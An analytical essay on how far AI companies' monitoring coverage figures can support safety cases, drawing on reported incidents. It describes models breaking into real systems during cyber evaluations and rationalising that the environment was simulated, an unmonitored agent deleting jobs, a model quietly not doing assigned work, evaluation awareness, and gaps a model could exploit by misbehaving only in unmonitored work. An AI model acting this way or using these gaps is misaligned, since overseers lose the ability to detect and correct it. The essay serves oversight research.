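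A coverage figure describes only the activity it counts. If evaluations were left out of the count, Anthropic could have monitored 100 percent of the traffic it counted and still missed all six of these runs. If evaluations were included, a random sample of 0.2 percent of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 1 percent chance of including any of the six. An even chance would have required sampling 11 percent of the runs.

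The evaluations more likely went unmonitored because they seemed safe than because their transcripts were hard to check. Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it began looking, and it observes that a test range containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk." The work was dangerous because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and had been told to break into something. The incidents therefore fit the conclusion of the four-step argument better than its first premise.

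The UK institute's tests show how much the setting can matter. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran one challenge 122 times with several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, agents took 19 actions against real targets across ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, as Rep. Casar's office describes it, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

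The institute's rate was ten runs in 122, or about one in 12, and Anthropic's was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The difference is weak evidence of whose models behaved better, because the institute repeated a single challenge while Anthropic's runs covered many. But a safety report could give either rate as the share of cyber evaluation runs in which a model attacked a real target.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

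Anthropic's July review also had a coverage gap. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling files for METR's planned independent investigation. They found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January.

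By then Anthropic had published its April update, which rated the overall risk as very low. The update reported errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said the company did not believe they posed significant safety risks at that level of capability. The update could not take the January incident into account.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, many non-cyber evaluations and the logs of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

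This is substantial evidence that the unmonitored work did not contain many more incidents of the same kind. How strong it is depends on the search's detection rate, and the only published test of that rate is the four known incidents, all of which the search caught. A search that catches just 47 percent of such incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of catching all four, so the rate could be that low. Even then, if there had been five further incidents, the chance that the search missed all five would be only 4 percent, so there were probably not that many.

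That calculation depends on any unknown incidents resembling the known ones. People who design a search around four known cases tend to build one that finds those four. The first scan also searched only for internet access, so it could have missed harm that an agent did entirely inside Anthropic's systems. No search of transcripts can find harm in work that left no transcript.

### The agent that deleted jobs

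One such case is the deletion of jobs at Anthropic described in the first section, which staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. An employee whose AI use the company was not logging had given an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents. Outdated instructions led the agent to start them with their permission checks turned off. Monitoring did not cover those agents either, and one of them deleted the jobs.

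Here the agents that nobody monitored could also act without asking permission, so both safeguards failed together. Someone estimating the risk in advance could easily have assumed that the two failures were independent. On that assumption, if 2 percent of agents have no monitoring and 2 percent have no permission checks, only 0.04 percent lack both. If the same agents lack both, the figure is 2 percent, which is 50 times as high.

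The discovery depended on the damage being obvious. People will soon notice an unlogged agent that deletes its colleagues' jobs, but they may never notice one that copies a confidential file or weakens a test. Known incidents from unlogged work therefore over-represent harm that is easy to see.

Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. But the company, quoted by Zvi, says its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees" or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

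### The incident that a monitor would have read and missed

Higher coverage alone might not have caught the most serious cyber incident, the one involving Mythos 5. Anthropic tested its newer safeguards on transcripts of the incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. The cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked all three incidents from the July report, and the filters for Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5.

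Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this as true and so judged that the model was doing no real harm. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they wrote that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. They have since said they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what it said.

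The staff changed their minds after rerunning the model from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing.

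The company also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action on its own, without the reasoning that led to it. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system. A monitor might therefore do better on such cases if it judged the actions before reading the model's explanation, although this experiment did not test that.

In this case, oversight missed the run, and one type of monitor would not have detected the harm even if it had read every word. The four-step argument predicts this combination, but it happened only once, and other safeguards would have caught it. Anthropic also tested the monitors on incidents it already understood, so the detection results may overstate how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar harm.

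Tests before release had not given warning either. Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. When it later built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, and two newer models roughly 30 percent. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because the environment was in fact simulated, the company is cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

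### Eleven months without biology filters

The largest known gap in Anthropic's safeguards, by volume, led to no known harm. As the first section described, Anthropic's biological-weapon filters did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had screened these people, often inadequately, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

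Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could later have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

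This is good evidence that the uncovered risk was low, partly because the search covered every human message instead of a sample. Anthropic adds that most of the conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would probably take sustained work. Zvi is less sure about that, because someone stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the evidence. If staff drew their sample of 30 from the 378 transcripts that the model had flagged, as many as 34 of the 378 could be concerning. A malicious contractor would also be hardest to spot in these transcripts, because everyone in a red-teaming exercise asks for dangerous things. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job with one of its vendors.

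The same transcripts could help measure the detection rate. Red-teamers deliberately ask for harmful biological content, so Anthropic could calculate what share of those requests Sonnet 5 flagged.

Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so the company now rates the risk that its models posed at the time as low instead of very low. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that it has other gaps like this it doesn't know about.

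### Poor work that is hard to recognise

An agent can also do harm by leaving work undone without saying so. In a controlled experiment, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to look for new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude was willing to refine existing methods but not to invent new ones, and staff discovered this only three days later, when they went through the notebook by hand. Zvi doubts that Claude was wrong to refuse such a task, but agrees that it should have said it was refusing.

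A monitor would struggle to detect a model holding back on work that often fails anyway, however many transcripts it read. Suppose a model fails 80 of 100 hard tasks when it tries its best, and 85 when it holds back on some of them. Only about one in 17 of those 85 failures is due to holding back, and a single failed attempt may not show whether it is one of them. Comparing matched groups of tasks could reveal that the model holds back without identifying any particular case. A company could therefore monitor 99.9 percent of an agent's work and still detect only a small share of this kind of harm.

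Tests for broken rules would not settle the matter either, since a model can do poor work without breaking a restriction. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra could detect when someone was evaluating it. According to Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its own tests less useful.

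### How much a few incidents can show

All four of Anthropic's cyber incidents, as well as the job deletion, came from work that the company monitored lightly or not at all. They are weaker evidence of a pattern than five independent incidents would be, because the four cyber incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, after the same sort of misconfiguration, and so are closer to one event than to four. If monitoring covered half of the company's agent activity and harm occurred at random, five independent incidents would all fall in the uncovered half about 3 percent of the time, but two would do so 25 percent of the time.

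The incidents may be better evidence about how models behave in one kind of task. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology says that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, a model kept pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that both companies' models seemed intent on finishing their assigned evaluations and showed no sign of independent goals. An agent answering emails may have no comparable reason to break into anything, whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

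The public record is also selective. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a copy of Mythos 5 check a draft of the August risk report against internal documents. The model objected that the company had fully redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment. Outsiders can't tell whether monitoring covered the work in which that incident happened.

Anthropic's routine monitoring did not raise the alarm in any of the known failures. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review that found the first three cyber incidents, and staff preparing files for METR found the fourth. The missing jobs revealed the unlogged agent. In April, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key to models beyond their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which ran without biology filters and which the contractors could access for roughly two weeks.

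This weakens one argument for safety. As Zvi reads the August report, Anthropic argues partly that its monitoring would have picked up signs if its models were badly misaligned in general. Zvi replies that the company didn't notice its models breaking into real systems until it went looking. The argument still has some force for misbehaviour that appears in everything a model does, because even light sampling should find it, but much less for rare acts that occur mainly in an unmonitored kind of work.

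According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from very low to low. The company said its arguments probably still supported the very low rating, but that it was allowing for uncertainty.

Even a much longer list of incidents would not be enough to calculate the risk ratio. Covered work often has safeguards that block harmful actions as well as monitors that record them, and blocked actions rarely make the news. Covered agents might attempt harmful actions as often as uncovered agents but succeed less often. To find out, a company would have to count blocked attempts as well as incidents, and divide each count by the amount of work it came from.

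## What coverage figures can support in a safety case

AI companies publish monitoring figures partly to persuade outsiders that their agents are safe enough to use. A safety case sets out such an argument in full, with its evidence. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, usually for a regulator. Marie Buhl and colleagues proposed in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that AI developers do the same. In their account, a safety case states its scope (the system and the use it covers) and an objective, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below some level. Arguments then connect the objective to the evidence.

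The arguments in a safety case usually form a tree. The top claim might be "our coding agents will not cause a catastrophe in the next six months." The authors divide it into narrower claims that would together make it true, and keep dividing those until each rests on evidence such as a test result or a log. A critic can then challenge one branch and see which claims above it no longer hold.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four types. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For very advanced systems, developers might also defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. Coverage figures mainly support the argument from control. They can also support the argument from trustworthiness, if monitors would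 have noticed bad behaviour and found none, but they don't show whether a system is capable of causing a catastrophe.

Recent company reports have a similar structure. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its rating of the risk from misalignment with eight numbered claims. The February *Risk Report* had started with reasons to expect few problems even before testing, such as experience with earlier models. The August edition starts by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because if models can't hide misbehaviour, seeing little of it is good evidence that there is little.

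### What the inference requires

Reduced to one sentence, the argument from coverage is that a company monitored a certain share of its agents' activity and found little harm, so the risk is low. It needs five premises:

1. The unit of coverage tracks harm.
2. Somebody has measured the detection rate on realistic cases.
3. Uncovered risk has a known upper limit.
4. Detection comes early enough to prevent the harm or undo it.
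5. Conditions have not changed since the company collected its figures.

OpenAI's figures show why the unit of coverage matters. In March 2026, the company reported 99.9 percent coverage of its internal coding traffic. In October, METR estimated that when OpenAI's internal agents ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, the company's monitoring could reach only about 75 to 94 percent of their traffic, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). Both figures can be right, because they describe different traffic at different times. The break-even risk ratio, above which most of the harm is in unmonitored traffic, is 999 at 99.9 percent coverage, about 16 at 94 percent and three at 75 percent. Agents' risks could easily differ by a factor of three or 16 because of the work they do. Since both figures count traffic, neither measures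 what share of the expected harm was in traffic that could be monitored.

Detection rates are harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts that researchers write to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that the published results aren't enough for outsiders to assess how well the monitoring works. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged these transcripts, but not how often the flagged ones got through later filters and reached a person. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything employees had reported, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees catch only obvious cases.

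A made-up example shows how little coverage figures can support. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. Employees flag only the 20 obvious ones, and the monitor flags those plus eight of the subtle ones. The monitor's detection rate is only 28 percent, even though it flagged everything the employees flagged and some things they missed, which is also what OpenAI reported.

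Synthetic attacks avoid this problem because researchers know where the harm is, but the results apply to real models only if the attacks resemble what a real model would do. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the company's evaluations would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. But testing a monitor on attacks in which the model spells out its plan would overstate how well the monitor works against a model that reasons this way. The detection rate also depends on which records the monitor sees. METR (2026) reports that when one of its researchers tested Anthropic's monitors from inside the company, what the monitors caught depended on which of the researcher's activities they covered.

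Companies can put an upper bound on uncovered risk with random audits or by searching old records for a particular kind of harm. The search of 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports a bound on break-ins over the internet, but gives little basis for one on less noticeable harms, such as a weakened safety test. Neither method works for unlogged activity, so a safety case has to treat unlogged agents separately, by restricting what they can do or by assuming the worst about them.

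### Late detection and changed conditions

Most of these coverage figures describe offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they have happened. OpenAI described alerts within 30 minutes for serious cases. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. After an alert, staff can remove faulty code before anyone relies on it, but they can't get back confidential files that the agent has sent to a stranger.

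The August *Risk Report* therefore makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible harms. A slow monitor may be enough for reversible harms, but it must still be faster than the damage. Anthropic was slow to discover some incidents, including the January 2026 break-in, which it found about seven months later, in August.

Coverage figures also go out of date. The August report, which The Next Web says was published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, so some of the report's sampling rates were too low. It had also paused higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to watch them. After these changes, the old figures understated coverage. Figures could also come to overstate it if a new model is better at hiding,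 or if employees start giving agents a kind of work that the monitors don't cover.

Training a model against a monitor can also change the monitor's detection rate, because a model penalised for whatever the monitor flags may learn to avoid the flag instead of the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for its training environments to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. A detection rate that a company measured before such training may not hold afterwards, so the company would have to measure it again with new attacks.

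### How much light sampling can catch

Low coverage can still be strong evidence against some kinds of failure. Suppose a company monitors a random 0.2 percent of its agents' actions, and the monitor recognises 80 percent of the harmful ones it reads. The chance of catching any particular harmful action is 0.002 × 0.8, or 0.16 percent. If a faulty model takes *n* harmful actions and the chances of catching them are independent, then:

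chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − coverage × detection rate)^*n*

The table gives the result for three levels of coverage, with a detection rate of 80 percent throughout.

| Harmful actions | 0.2% monitored | 25% monitored | None monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 20% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 89% | 0% |
| 100 | 15% | over 99.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 80% | over 99.9% | 0% |

This formula has to use the coverage of the traffic in which the fault appears. A company that monitors half of its traffic will never catch a fault confined to the other half, however often it recurs.

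Even when light sampling works, it detects harmful behavior late. At 0.2 percent coverage, the model would take about 433 harmful actions before the company had an even chance of catching one. That delay may be tolerable if each action is a slightly misleading status report, but sampling at this rate is useless against an agent that needs to do something terrible only once.

Independence is also a demanding assumption. Suppose all 1,000 harmful actions occur in ten long sessions, and the company samples whole sessions instead of single actions. Each session has a 2 percent chance of being picked, so the chance of picking at least one of the ten is about 18 percent. The chance of catching the model therefore falls from 80 percent to at most about 18 percent, even though the coverage and detection rates are unchanged.

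An average detection rate can also hide a blind spot. A monitor with a rate of 80 percent might have a four-in-five chance of recognising each harmful action, in which case it will catch almost any fault with enough repetition. Or it might always recognise four kinds of harm out of five and never recognise the fifth, in which case it will never catch a model that does only the fifth kind. Since nobody knows beforehand which kind a model will do, the second monitor's overall chance of catching it can't rise above 80 percent. Readers can't tell these monitors apart from the average alone, so companies should publish detection rates for each kind of attack.

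### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

The August *Risk Report* makes a distinction that closely fits this arithmetic. Misalignment is pervasive if it affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent if it appears only in particular ones. For example, a model that slants all the research it works on is pervasively misaligned, while the misalignment is context-dependent if the model misbehaves only when an agent's task involves its own successor.

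How far a clean record should reassure anyone depends on which type they are worried about. Suppose that before looking at any monitoring data, an analyst puts the chance that a model has a pervasive fault at 10 percent, and expects such a fault to produce 1,000 harmful actions. The company samples 0.2 percent of actions, with a detection rate of 80 percent, and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a pervasive fault falls to about 2 percent:

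(0.1 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 0.022

If the analyst had instead been worried about a fault that would appear in a single action, the same clean record would leave the chance within one or two hundredths of a percentage point of 10 percent. Monitoring therefore provides practically no evidence about this fault, although it provides real evidence about the earlier one.

Anthropic's ratings mostly follow this pattern. The company considers it "very unlikely" that severe pervasive misalignment exists without its knowledge. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues instead that the expected harm is low, partly because current models are not capable enough to carry out all the steps a catastrophe would take.

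The ratings for mitigation seem to run in the opposite direction. Anthropic calls catastrophic harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated," but calls such harm from the pervasive kind only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, even though a fault that appears everywhere should be easier to catch. The reason is probably that the misalignment is unknown. A clumsy pervasive fault would already have been found, so one that is still unknown after months of testing and use would have to be well hidden. A model that had hidden it that long would probably be good at evading the remaining safeguards too. Checking leaves behind the faults that are hardest to detect, so the detection rate a company measures on ordinary faults will overstate its chance of catching them.

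For most reversible harms from internal use, Anthropic's argument for mitigation has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of those would fall in monitored traffic, monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. If each step had a 90 percent chance of holding given the ones before it, the argument would hold 66 percent of the time. The most doubtful step is that many attempts would fall in monitored traffic. A model could misbehave only in unmonitored work, either because it had noticed the gap or because whatever triggers the misbehaviour happens to be common there. Anthropic also excludes diffuse sandbagging, in which a model holds back a little on many tasks, from this argument. As the previous section described, a monitor may fail to recognise such sandbagging even with the full record.

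Anthropic acknowledges most of these weaknesses. The limitations it lists include covert capabilities stronger than it believes its models have, sudden changes as models grow, more awareness of being evaluated, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Zvi complains that Anthropic concedes such objections in the report without changing the report's conclusions.

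### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

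Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and had no evidence beyond the internal report, so they could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not check its coverage figures. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, and made no redactions.

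In Clymer's terms, METR accepted the argument that the models were unable to cause a catastrophe but was not persuaded by the argument from control. This is reassuring only while the models stay limited. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed four companies and judged that their agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission). The agents still lacked the means to make these highly robust against attempts to find and stop them, but METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. If it does, the safety case will have to rely on monitoring where it now relies on inability, and the reviewers didn't think the evidence for monitoring was strong enough.

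METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) also considered several of the supporting claims in an earlier report, on Claude Opus 4.6, to be weak. METR was confident that the risk was very low partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

### What a clean record can prove

Engineers worked out long ago how little such a record can establish about rare failures. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied the problem for critical software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and before seeing it run an observer considers every rate equally plausible. If it then runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is:

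*t*/(*t* + *s*)

When *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so six weeks without an accident justify only even odds of another six. To be 99 percent sure of one safe year, you would need 99 years of safe operation. The usual target for the most critical aircraft systems was no more than one failure in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other kinds of evidence, such as experience with similar products and formal proof, and concluded that adding these would still not be enough to support targets that extreme.

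Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying in traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars did no worse, the cars would have to cover this distance without a single death:

−ln(0.05)/(1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. AI companies collect experience far faster because they can run many thousands of agents at once. But they replace their models every few months, and an old model's record is only indirect evidence about the next model.

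Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than one in a million of its agents' actions are harmful. By the rule of three, with perfect detection it would have to check 3 million actions at random and find no harm. With a detection rate of 80 percent, it would have to check 3.75 million. At 0.2 percent coverage, its agents would have to take nearly 1.9 billion actions to allow that many checks. A large developer might manage this in a reasonable time, so monitoring could support a claim about a rate this low, but it could not by itself support a claim that no agent will cause a catastrophe in ten years.

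All these calculations assume that somebody would notice a failure. A fatal car crash is hard to miss, but Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems without anyone at the company noticing for months. When discovery takes that long, a few weeks without a known incident are weak evidence that there were none. METR had other reasons for its judgement about Opus 4.6, including the evidence in Anthropic's report. Nobody really starts out thinking every failure rate is equally plausible, and experience with earlier models justifies some confidence from the start. But a safety case should attribute that confidence to the earlier models and to judgements about how similar the new one is, not to the clean record.

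### When several safeguards fail together

Developers reply that they don't rely on monitoring alone. Anthropic's August report also describes security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), sandboxes that isolate agents from the outside world, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block harmful actions. In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed alignment separately from monitoring and security before it considered particular routes to harm. This reply is fair, because a monitor that samples 0.2 percent of activity may be a reasonable last check if the other layers stop nearly everything.

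How much the layers add depends on whether they miss the same harmful actions. Four layers that each stop 90 percent of harmful actions let one in 10,000 through if they fail independently, but one in 20 if half of what each layer misses is also missed by all the others.

Layers of oversight can share a blind spot because they cover the same traffic. The unlogged agents at Anthropic, for example, had also been running without permission checks. Layers can also share a blind spot because they rely on the same evidence, as when two monitors both read the model's own account of what it is doing. A blind spot that comes from a shared assumption is harder to notice. In the cyber evaluations, staff believed that the test environments were cut off from the internet, so it seemed reasonable to run the models without their usual safeguards, monitor them lightly and tell them that everything was simulated.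 The belief was false, which undermined all of these decisions at once.

The same incidents also support the developers' side. In Anthropic's later tests on the worst of them, the monitors that could block actions caught what the monitor reading the model's reasoning had missed. The layers failed on different cases, which is what layered monitoring depends on.

A company can find out how much its layers overlap by sending the same test attacks through all of them and counting how many get past every one. Suppose it runs 1,000 attacks, and a sandbox and a monitor each miss 100. If 10 attacks get past both, the layers are about independent. If 100 do, the second layer has added nothing. Each layer's success rate is the same in both cases, so a company that multiplies the rates together in its safety case is assuming the independence it needs to show.

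### Figures that would support a claim

GovAI recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. It also recommends that they report the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to human reviewers, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. The attacks should resemble real ones, or the other figures mean little. Anthropic's August report partly meets these recommendations, with coverage rates for several kinds of traffic and some results for the filter between its monitors and its staff.

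These figures mostly describe covered traffic. A safety case also needs evidence about risk outside that coverage and about how the layers work together. The table lists what a company could justifiably claim from each figure.

| Figure | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Coverage for each kind of traffic, with the unit and an estimate of the harm at stake | How much of the possible harm was within a monitor's reach |
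| Share of realistic attacks that reviewers escalate, for each kind of attack | An upper limit on harm of those kinds in covered traffic |
| Results of random audits of uncovered traffic, with the auditors' detection rate | An upper limit on recognisable harm in uncovered traffic |
| Amount of activity that nobody logged, and what those agents were able to do | How bad the harm could be where no audit is possible |
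| Time from a harmful action to its detection and to the response | Which harms staff could prevent or undo |
| Share of attacks that get past every layer | How much the layers protect in combination |
| Dates of the measurements, and changes to models and monitoring since | How long the other claims remain valid |

Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions in a month. It monitors a random quarter of them, and staff confirm no harmful ones. In tests of the whole pipeline, reviewers escalate 36 percent of realistic attacks. Each harmful action then has a 9 percent chance of being found. If there had been 32 or more, the chance of finding none would be below 5 percent. The company could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that its agents took fewer than 32 harmful actions of the tested kinds that month. Whether this counts as low risk depends on how much damage 31 such actions could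 do.
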